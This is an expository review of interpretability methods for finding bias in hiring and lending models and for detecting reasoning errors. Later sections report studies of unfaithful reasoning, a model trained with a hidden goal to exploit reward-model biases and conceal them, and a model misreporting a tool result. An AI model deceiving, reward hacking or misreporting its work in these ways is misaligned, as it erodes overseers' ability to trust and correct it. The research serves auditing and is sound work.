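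Newer models may be less biased. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a hiring test in which researchers added demographic cues to CVs and asked models to score them again. The cues had no statistically significant effect on the scores or rankings from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The paper warns that this doesn't show the models are unbiased. Changing the cues altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlist about as much as rerunning the same CVs did, and altered GPT-6.1 Sol's less than a rerun did. Random variation on that scale could hide a real bias. Internal measurements might avoid some of this noise, because a model's internal state on a fixed prompt barely changes until the software starts choosing words at random, but OpenAI's customers have no access to those states.

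### Removing bias by editing a direction

Karvonen and Marks then removed most of the bias from the open models by editing their internal states. For each layer, they used this procedure:

1. Run the model on short, artificial decision scenarios and average its internal states for each group, such as Black and White applicants.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its usual variation so that a few erratic entries don't dominate, and rescale the result to a length of 1. This gives a race direction, $u$.
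3. Measure how far each group's average points along $u$, and call the midpoint $b$.
4. When the model processes a real CV, move every internal state $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v + (b - v \cdot u)\,u .$$

Suppose the two groups average 6 and 2 along the race direction. The edit gives every applicant the midpoint value, 4, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers had first tried the simpler method of setting the value to zero, but it badly damaged some models, and Gemma 3 stopped giving valid answers. Neither group's average in this example is near zero, which suggests why that method could be so disruptive.

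The edit typically reduced bias to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral and by 1–3.7% for Gemma 3. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan edited a different kind of internal representation in two smaller models. It removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

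The edit also greatly reduced the bias from college names, even though the race direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. The researchers consider this their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, which would mean the models had worked out a proxy for race on their own.

Neither Fuentes and Mueller nor Karvonen and Marks used an attribution graph. The hiring bias depended on a combination of name and context, yet editing the race and gender directions alone removed most of it. Similarly, neutralising either A or B in the two-input example removes the whole gap. An engineer can therefore sometimes repair an interaction without mapping it, which counts against needing a graph.

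The engineer has to know which trait to look for. A race direction wouldn't help the lender with a penalty for mothers who had taken career breaks. Nobody would compute a direction for that combination unless they already suspected the penalty, though an attribution graph might give them a reason to suspect it.

### Connections behind nationality and gender bias

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* looked for the connections responsible for biased text in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. The nodes of its graphs are attention heads and MLPs. The researchers used prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities and similar prompts for 320 professions.

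For nationality, they took the ten most likely next words and used another model to rate whether each one made the sentence positive or negative. The bias measure is the total probability of the positive words minus that of the negative ones, so totals of 30% and 18% would give 0.12. For professions, they compared male and female words in the same way. The sentences given to the rating model include the nationality, so any bias in that model would affect the nationality results.

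The researchers scored the connections using edge attribution patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version that replaced the nationality with "Abc" or "Emirati". They chose "Emirati" because they had found no bias in the models' sentences about Emiratis. Each connection's score estimates how much the bias measure would change if only that connection carried its signal from the corrupted prompt. The method scores every connection with two forward runs and one backward run, whereas testing them individually would take a run for each.

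The highest-scoring connections were concentrated in a few layers. This sounds convenient for an engineer, but the researchers also found two problems:

- **The connections were unstable.** Adding "As expected" to the start of the sentence changed which ones ranked highest, though the meaning was almost the same. So did further training on unrelated text, which left the bias itself unchanged.
- **They had other uses.** Disabling them reduced biased output but also made the models worse at recognising names and judging whether sentences were grammatical.

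The instability could mean that the models produce the same bias by different routes, or that the scores are unreliable. Either way, an auditor who found which connections were responsible for the bias with one wording of a loan application couldn't assume the same connections were responsible with another wording.

The study compared the edited models with the originals, but not with models edited based on a feature-level test. It therefore can't show whether using the graph revealed anything that scoring heads one at a time would have missed. Edge attribution patching also scores each connection separately, so it can miss backup paths just as feature-level tests can.

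### Stereotypes and facts about gender

Removing gender bias from a model should stop it from treating "nurse" as female, but it should still treat "sister" as female. *GKnow* tests whether gender stereotypes can be separated from factual knowledge about gender in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. The researchers built a set of 91,490 prompts and used 6,992 of them. Some prompts depend on facts about words ("The sister identifies as", followed by "female") and others on stereotypes ("The nurse identifies as").

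They scored connections with a refined version of edge attribution patching. The score of each connection is

$$d \times \frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4 + g_5}{5},$$

where $d$ is how much the output of the sending component changes between the original and the counterfactual prompt. Each $g$ is the sensitivity of the model's result to the receiving component's input at one of five points between the two prompts. Suppose $d$ is 2 and the sensitivities are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the score is 1. A method that measured sensitivity only at a point where it was 0 would have concluded that the connection didn't matter.

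For each type of prompt, the researchers then found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour, and tested it on the other types. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts that gave the gender with a pronoun, such as "She identifies as". Circuits for factual prompts also worked well on stereotyped ones. The type of answer made only a modest difference. On average, circuits for prompts that ended in a gender word recovered 77.2% of the behaviour on other prompts of that type and 72.9% on prompts that ended in a pronoun.

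The researchers also scored individual neurons in the same models. Disabling the neurons most important for stereotyped answers made the models much worse at getting factual gender right. Some bias benchmarks did not detect this damage. If a model becomes less likely to write "she" after both "nurse" and "sister", a test that includes only "nurse" will show an improvement.

Some overlap between the circuits is to be expected, because the model has to write "female" in both cases, so the last steps are probably the same even if the earlier ones differ. A circuit whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs can't show whether a head carries a stereotype and a fact as separate signals. A transcoder graph might distinguish them, and an engineer could then try to cut the path from "nurse" to "female" while leaving the path from "sister" intact. The overlap among neurons suggests this would be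 difficult.

### Groups of input variables that act together

Moradi's Modules of Influence is a method for models that use tables of data. It builds a graph whose nodes are input variables and whose edges come from attribution scores such as SHAP values. The graph doesn't represent anything inside the model.

The method first calculates a SHAP value for every variable and every person. By default, it links two variables if their SHAP values tend to be large, whether positive or negative, for the same people. The strength of the link is the cosine similarity of the two variables' absolute SHAP values. A standard algorithm then divides the graph into modules, which are groups of closely linked variables. Each module gets a bias exposure score, which measures how much its contribution to the results differs between groups of people.

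In the two-input example, the sizes of the Shapley values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 for B. Their cosine similarity is 0.9, so the method would link A and B. But it would also link variables that don't interact. If the score added 0.6 for A and 0.6 for B, every Shapley value would have a size of 0.3 and the similarity would be 1. A strong link therefore means that two variables matter for the same people, whether or not they interact.

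Moradi tests for interactions separately with a synergy score:

$$\text{Syn}(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B),$$

where $\Delta$ is the effect of removing a module. A positive score is supposed to show that two modules have a joint effect. Applied to the gap in the two-input example, the formula gives the opposite sign. Removing A, B or both removes the whole gap of 0.6, so the score is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.6. Now suppose that either of two variables could produce the whole gap without the other. Removing one would change nothing and removing both would remove 0.6, for a score of +0.6. An auditor who looked only for positive scores would find backup variables and overlook pairs like A and B.

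The method did well at recovering groups of variables that the researcher had planted in artificial data, some of which interacted much as A and B do. Agreement with the true groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was as follows:

| Method | Agreement with planted groups |
|---|---|
| Modules of Influence | 0.78 ± 0.06 |
| Graph of SHAP interaction values | 0.69 ± 0.08 |
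| Correlations between the variables | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Standard statistical components (PCA/ICA) | 0.44 ± 0.09 |

The lead over the interaction graph is small enough that the two ranges overlap.

On real data, a few modules accounted for most of the bias exposure. In one example with twelve modules, a module of five variables scored 2.13, twice the next highest score, while one of 43 variables scored only 0.01. Moradi claims that the method locates bias "more effectively than feature-wise baselines", but the paper compares it only with methods that group variables or map their interactions, not with bias tests of one variable at a time. Moradi also calls the reductions in bias from adjusting the worst modules measurable but gives no figures. The evidence supports the method as a way of grouping variables but doesn't show that it is better at testing for bias.

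### Shortcuts in an image generator

Mohammad and Bayazıt make the most direct claim for graphs, reporting that theirs revealed "shortcut circuits" that ordinary heatmaps couldn't show. A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that mattered most at one layer of the network. Their graph shows connections between the network's channels. In some generated faces, it reportedly showed early texture detectors feeding directly into a demographic attribute, bypassing the channels for facial structure. The researchers interpret this as the model confusing race with lighting.

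The claim is partly true by definition, since a heatmap has no connections and can't display a circuit. But someone using heatmaps might still suspect the same bias if a heatmap highlighted shadows instead of facial features, and the researchers didn't compare how many biased cases each method caught. The paper also defines an edge as joining only channels in neighbouring layers, which contradicts its example of a long-range edge.

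The researchers identify the biased part of the graph by selecting channels whose importance rises with a measure of bias. A similar rule, requiring a positive correlation with membership of the disadvantaged group, would fail on the first network for the two-input example. The activities of A, B and $h_1$ are uncorrelated with membership, and the correlation for $h_2$ is about −0.58, so the rule would select none of them, although together they produce the entire penalty.

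To show that the selected circuits cause bias, Mohammad and Bayazıt changed some of the random numbers that the generator turns into a picture, then measured how much a concept changed in the picture. The average effect was above 0.34 for the shortcut circuits and below 0.05 for other channels. This is evidence that those inputs affect the concept, but they feed the whole network, so the effect could have passed through any part of it. To test the circuit itself, the researchers would have had to change a channel or connection inside the generator, as the usual standards for a causal claim require.

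The 41% fall in disparity comes from a comparison of several models:

| Image generator | Disparity |
|---|---|
| With attention, no bias penalty | 0.097 |
| With a bias penalty added | 0.070 |
| Full system | 0.041 |

Disparity falls by 41%, from 0.070 to 0.041. The paper's text calls the 0.070 model "unregularized", but in the table that model already has a bias penalty. The full system reduces disparity by 58% compared with the model that has no penalty.

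The mislabelling understates the result, but a bigger problem is that the full system adds heatmaps, graphs, causal tests and a repair procedure together. Removing only the causal tests raised disparity by 22% in an experiment on text data. The researchers give no such figure for removing only the graphs, so the graphs' contribution to the 41% is unknown.

The measure of disparity is also hard to interpret because it compares the average output for different groups, and faces from different groups can differ in appearance without any unfairness. The experiment shows that the full training system narrowed the gap in average output, but not that a graph found a bias another test had missed.

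### Interpretability research in finance

Banks have an obvious interest in these methods, but published work on bias is at an early stage. Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, studied how GPT-2 Small identifies possible violations of fair lending law. They calculated how much each layer and attention head contributed to the difference between the logits of two answers. They aimed to explain a model that monitors compliance, so they didn't test whether a lending model is biased.

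Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, used sparse autoencoders to look for biased language in loan documents. They wrote several biased statements about gender, marital status and ethnicity, and noted which features were consistently active. For new text, they calculated a "bias ratio", the share of active features that are among those they had noted. If the ratio is above a threshold, the system flags the text for a person to review.

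The reported results cover five invented sentences. The system flagged three, including one that called an applicant high-risk because she was a single mother with an irregular income. The flagged sentences had ratios of 0.36 to 0.41, while the two neutral sentences had ratios of 0.25 and 0.28. The neutral ratios are fairly high, so many of the "bias" features probably respond to loan documents in general. Five sentences are also too few to estimate how often the system would make mistakes.

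More importantly, the system detects biased wording in a text but doesn't check whether a model treats applicants differently. If a model refused mothers in neutral language, the system would flag nothing. The system might also create a disparity, because an applicant who truthfully described herself as a single mother could trigger a review that a married applicant would avoid. The experiment didn't compare outcomes between groups or use an attribution graph.

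The paper has stronger results on other tasks. Tatsat and Shater asked a Gemma model to rate the sentiment of financial statements, then amplified a feature for credit risk. The number of "very positive" statements it labelled correctly rose from 654 to 953. This shows that changing a single feature can alter a model's financial judgements, but that is different from detecting discrimination.

Most of the wider uses in the paper are proposals, including credit scoring, fraud detection and regulatory compliance. The researchers acknowledge that financial firms have not widely adopted these methods. The trade publication Risk.net published the work by Tatsat and Shater as a technical paper in September 2026. A month later, in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) presented a podcast with the two researchers about using such methods to monitor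 AI.

### Direct comparisons with feature-level tests

None of these studies compares an attribution graph with a feature-level bias test on the same language model, and no other published study appears to have done so. *GKnow* comes closest, because it applies both a graph and neuron scores to the same two models. But it was designed to check whether stereotypes and facts overlap, and it found with both methods that they do. It didn't examine whether either method detected bias that the other missed.

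The hiring task used by Karvonen and Marks would be a good basis for comparing feature-level tests with attribution graphs. The bias depends on a combination of details, the size of the gap is known, and the bias appears in open models. Researchers could give each method to a different team and see which team could identify the details that trigger the bias. Ready-made transcoders exist for Gemma 3.

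The main obstacle is length, as it is for loan applications. The CVs in that task can run to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens, so researchers would first need to find a much shorter prompt that still produced the bias.

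## Do graphs warn of other failures better than simpler signals do?

Attribution graphs have been compared with simpler signals for failures such as arithmetic mistakes, where someone can check whether each answer is right, but not for bias. A graph contains the model's output scores, the activity of its features, and the connections between those features. A tester can get the output scores just by running the model, and the feature activity by adding a transcoder. Only the connections require tracing, so the question is how much they improve predictions of failure beyond the other two.

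### Predicting wrong steps

Meta's *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* has the most detailed comparison. It introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which predicts whether each step of a model's written reasoning is correct. The researchers tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. CRV has four stages:

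1. Train a per-layer transcoder for every MLP and put the transcoders in place of the MLPs.
2. Build an attribution graph for the last token of each reasoning step, and prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
3. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of numbers. Some describe it as a whole, such as the number of active features and the uncertainty of the output. Others describe the nodes, such as their average activity and influence. The rest describe the connections, such as how dense they are and how short the path is from the prompt to the output.
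4. Give these numbers to a classifier made of many small decision trees, trained on steps with known labels.

For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, a larger Llama model judged each step and a program checked it, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the two agreed. For GSM8K, they used only the larger model's judgments. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution because it is unclear whether a sound calculation based on an earlier wrong number counts as correct.

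The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Task | Share of steps that were wrong | CRV | Best other method | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 | 53.63 |
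| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 | 54.41 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 | 56.02 |

The best methods that didn't use graphs relied only on the logits. For Boolean logic, the best signal was the probability of the most likely token. For the other two tasks, it was "energy", a score that combines all the logits.

AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, so a detector with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose CRV checks 10,000 arithmetic steps, of which 120 are wrong. At the setting that catches 95% of the errors, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. That makes 114 correct alarms and about 3,660 false ones, so only 3% of the alarms are correct. On Boolean logic, the same calculation gives 19 correct alarms and about 7,900 false ones. The Boolean result is less certain, because the test data contained only about 50 wrong steps.

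CRV transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the 62.55 for energy, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.77 on Boolean logic, worse than guessing. Compared with classifiers trained only on the task being tested, one trained on all three tasks did almost as well on arithmetic and slightly better on GSM8K, but it scored only 65.18 on Boolean logic. The graphs therefore seem to contain signs of particular kinds of mistake, but no general sign of error that works across tasks.

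Some of these signs appear before the mistake. The researchers also built graphs at the last token before each step. With these graphs, AUROC fell to 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on Boolean logic but stayed at about 70 on GSM8K.

### How much the connections contributed

To find out which information mattered, the researchers retrained the arithmetic classifier several times, each time leaving out one group of measures. AUROC fell only from 92.47 to 90.89 without the measures of connections, but it fell to 89.62 without those of the whole graph and to 88.31 without those of the nodes.

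The connections were therefore the least important group, although the test probably understates their value. The groups overlap, so one can partly make up for the loss of another, and the node measures include influence scores, which require a graph. The study didn't include a classifier trained on feature activity alone, so most of CRV's advantage might come from the transcoder's features rather than the graph.

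The best example of a repair also depended on a single feature. Llama had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 when it should have added 7. CRV flagged the step, partly because one late feature was unusually active, and the researchers traced this to a feature for multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by amplifying a multiplication feature. These two cases were selected, but they show that features found this way can cause mistakes. Someone monitoring the multiplication feature alone would have seen the same unusual activity, if they had known which of the 131,072 features in that layer to watch.

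The probes that CRV beat look weak. They did little better than guessing, and on two of the three tasks the best layer was layer 0, where each token's state is only its embedding. A probe at that layer gets the words of the step but no information about how the model used them. The probes also had few wrong steps to learn from, especially on Boolean logic.

Later work suggests that good probes for this job are hard to build. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on reasoning models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. No single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning.

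That result also raises a doubt about CRV, because Meta's baselines did not include length. The total number of active features was one of the measures that differed between correct and incorrect GSM8K steps. Each token can have at most 128 active features per layer, so this total rises with the length of the text. CRV may partly measure length, and comparing it with a length rule would show how much of its advantage remains.

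A classifier can also be accurate for the wrong reason. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format explained the entire result. Similarly, if mothers' applications tended to be longer or used a different form, a classifier trained on graphs might learn to detect those differences.

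*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses circuit tracing to explain what probes detect. For toxic language, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal, so a tester could have monitored just those two. For the sentiment of film reviews, the features in the graphs only partly recovered the direction that the probe used, so the probe, the simpler signal, contained information that the graphs' features lacked. The paper suggests that this is because sentiment depends on the whole sentence, including metaphor and negation.

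### Reasoning that doesn't match the computation

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. This matters to a lender, whose model might reject a mother's loan application because of her career break and then give a neutral reason.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, describes a clear case of Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a hint. The problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt said that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, 0.8 traced back to the 4 in the hint and the 5 in the next step, so the model had divided 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for either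 number moved the model away from 0.8.

An output test also showed that the model worked backward from the hint. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps changed to reach the new one. On a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, it got the right answer regardless of the hint. Anyone who suspected that the model was copying the hint could have confirmed it without a graph. The graph showed the details of the backward calculation, but because it held attention fixed, it couldn't show why the model attended to the hint.

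*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a method intended to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically. It uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the transcoders from the CRV study. For each sentence of reasoning, CIE-Scorer selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. It traces a small transcoder graph from those tokens and compresses the graph into a list of numbers. It makes a second list from the model's average internal state over the sentence.

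The method then draws two graphs of the whole text, with one node per sentence. The internal graph uses the lists from the traces, and the external graph uses the lists from the average states. In each, edges link consecutive sentences and sentences with similar lists. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs,

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[\alpha\big(A_1(i,j)-A_2(k,l)\big)^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|X_1(i)-X_2(k)\|^2\Big]\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}.$$

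Here $\pi$ matches sentences in one graph to sentences in the other, $A$ contains the strengths of the links, $X$ contains the sentences' lists, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between links and lists. The distance is large if even the best match pairs sentences with different contents or links.

The researchers tested the method on four sets of reasoning texts that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of texts that each method classified correctly. The judge is another language model with a scoring guide.

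| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Judge | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0 | Out of memory | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 78.0 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0 | 63.0 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0 | Out of memory | 70.2 | 64.3 |

CIE-Scorer was the most accurate on every dataset. Its lead over the judge on AQuA is 3.3 points in the paper's table but 5.4 in the text.

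This result is weaker evidence for graphs than it looks, because CIE-Scorer learned from labelled examples, while the judge and most of the other methods did not. Training also pushed the distance down for faithful texts and up for unfaithful ones, so a large distance doesn't by itself prove that the text and the computation disagree. The study didn't test a probe trained on the same labels using only the internal states, which would have been a fairer comparison. The people who wrote the labels judged from visible signs in the text, so the scores measure agreement with careful readers, who could miss a plausible excuse for a biased refusal.

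### Errors with retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Models still make mistakes even when the prompt contains the right document. Guo and colleagues looked for signs of these mistakes in graphs where each node stands for a token at one layer. From each of three sets of questions that require facts from several passages, they took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to grade the answers.

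Graphs of correct answers had longer paths and denser connections, and relied less on a few central nodes. A neural network trained on half of the graphs classified the other half. Its accuracy, averaged over the three sets, was 11.53% higher than that of the only baseline, which was asking the model whether its own answer was right. Models often judge their own answers poorly, so this baseline is easy to beat. Comparing the network with a probe, or with a check of how much the answer overlaps with the documents, would have better tested whether the graph was needed.

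The researchers also used the graphs to design a repair. In a harder set of 667 questions that mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, the graphs of wrong answers showed that the question's words influenced each other less and had more influence on answer words that came from the documents. The researchers increased attention within the question in early layers, halved early attention to the documents, and strengthened the link between the question and the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. They tested the repair on the same questions they had used to diagnose the problem, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. They also didn't try other changes to attention for comparison, so the graphs may not have been necessary to find the gain.

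### A model with a hidden goal

The best-known use of attribution graphs in an audit involves a model that Anthropic trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers to imitate human judgement. Anthropic made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on documents describing these biases, rewarded it for exploiting some of them, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit others that they had never rewarded it for exploiting.

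The model's output was visibly odd. When asked for a one-line poem, the model usually added a cheerful verse about having written it. After listing top law schools, it often told the user to vote or to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. A reader would notice these habits but would have no obvious reason to connect them, and the model's training discouraged it from explaining them.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one that represented the reward-model biases. The feature was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that formatting. Several other features behaved similarly.

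The graphs showed how the model used these features. In the poem, the bias features combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. In the answer about law schools, they combined with law features to promote the advice about 9-1-1 and voting. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In the law school answer, it reduced mentions of 9-1-1 from 42% to 6% and mentions of voting from 56% to zero.

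A third graph separated two causes of one behaviour. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly, and stronger paths ran from ordinary cooking features straight to the answer. The researchers had rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes, and it seems to have learned this partly as a separate habit. Even so, reversing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A test of the bias features alone would have shown that they mattered but missed the other paths.

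The investigators knew what they were looking for because their colleagues had chosen the goal and written the list of biases. The transcoder's training text also included the invented documents. The investigators found the features before they built the graphs, so the graphs explained a problem that was already known. Anthropic later built a similar model and again found a feature for the biases, but its researchers said they didn't know whether this would have helped an auditing team, because they hadn't asked one to try.

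### Graphs before a model's release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an investigation of a flaw that nobody had planted in the model. An automated audit had found that the model sometimes misreported the results of a software tool. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported the tool's result as 491.

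The researchers first looked at individual features and found some related to deception, which suggested that the model might be lying. They then built an attribution graph, which pointed to a cause other than lying. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool. When it reported the result, attention carried forward both 491 and the tool's answer, and the model gave 491.

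But features for deception and mistakes were active just after the model wrote 491. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal states in words, also described the response as deceptive. The researchers concluded that the wrong report came from the earlier calculation, but that the model then recognised the report as misleading.

This is the best published example of a graph correcting an impression from single features. The researchers needed the graph to explain where the number came from and the single features to learn about what happened next. The audit of the model's behaviour had already pointed to a problem before they used either.

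The Opus 4.6 card keeps bias separate from this work. Its bias section consists of a test of political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which both examine the model's answers. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also uses evidence from inside the model. It reports signs that the model recognises some reckless actions as wrong while carrying them out. Researchers could establish this without a graph.

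### From errors to bias

CRV's training data included about 1,500 wrong arithmetic steps, each reliably labeled. An auditor rarely has such labels for bias, because a single refusal doesn't show whether the lender would have approved a similar father. The auditor could create labels by changing "mother" to "father" in each application and recording whether the decision changed. But this would already test those applications for bias, so a trained detector would be useful only where the swap is difficult, such as when many small details imply that the applicant is a mother. The poor transfer from arithmetic to word problems gives little reason to expect the detector to work there.

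A graph's shape is also a poor guide to bias. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin has the same shape as the path from Oakland through California to Sacramento. Similarly, a path from missed payments through unreliability to refusal could have the same shape as one from motherhood through unreliability to refusal. CRV's classifier uses counts and averages and ignores what the features represent, so it couldn't distinguish these two refusals. A bias detector would need the features' labels, which are uncertain.

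The hidden-goal and Opus 4.6 cases are more encouraging because in both a person read the labels and followed the connections. They resemble an audit in which an outcome test has already found a gap and the auditor is looking for the cause. Features for reward-model biases combined with features for the topic to produce the behaviour, much as a feature for motherhood might combine with one for a career break.

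A graph that shows no bias would be weak evidence that a model is fair. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is very likely to miss important computations in a safety audit, and that finding nothing should only slightly reduce concern about a model. If a lender offered a few such graphs as proof of fairness, they too should only slightly reduce concern.

### What an auditor would need

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes but needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, much as Birardi and Paulo reported. These times apply when the method works, and Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, an auditor who read the graphs for 100 refusals might be able to explain only about 25 of them.

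The computing power needed depends on whether a transcoder already exists. Meta's researchers regard CRV as a scientific instrument that needs far too much computing power for routine checking. They trained their transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B on 32 Nvidia H200 processors. After they released them, Shen and colleagues could run all their experiments on a single A100, an older processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Tracing only selected tokens roughly halved peak memory use, while CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets.

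An auditor may not need a transcoder trained on loan applications. When Meta's researchers trained theirs further on a million chat conversations, CRV's results didn't improve consistently. But if a lender has retrained the model, the old transcoder may no longer fit. Anthropic's researchers trained a new one for the model with the hidden goal.

An outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation to trace a commercial model such as Opus 4.6. The auditor could send matched applications and ask for the graphs, but would then depend on the developer's transcoder, feature labels and pruning choices. To check the graphs independently, the auditor would also need permission to run interventions.
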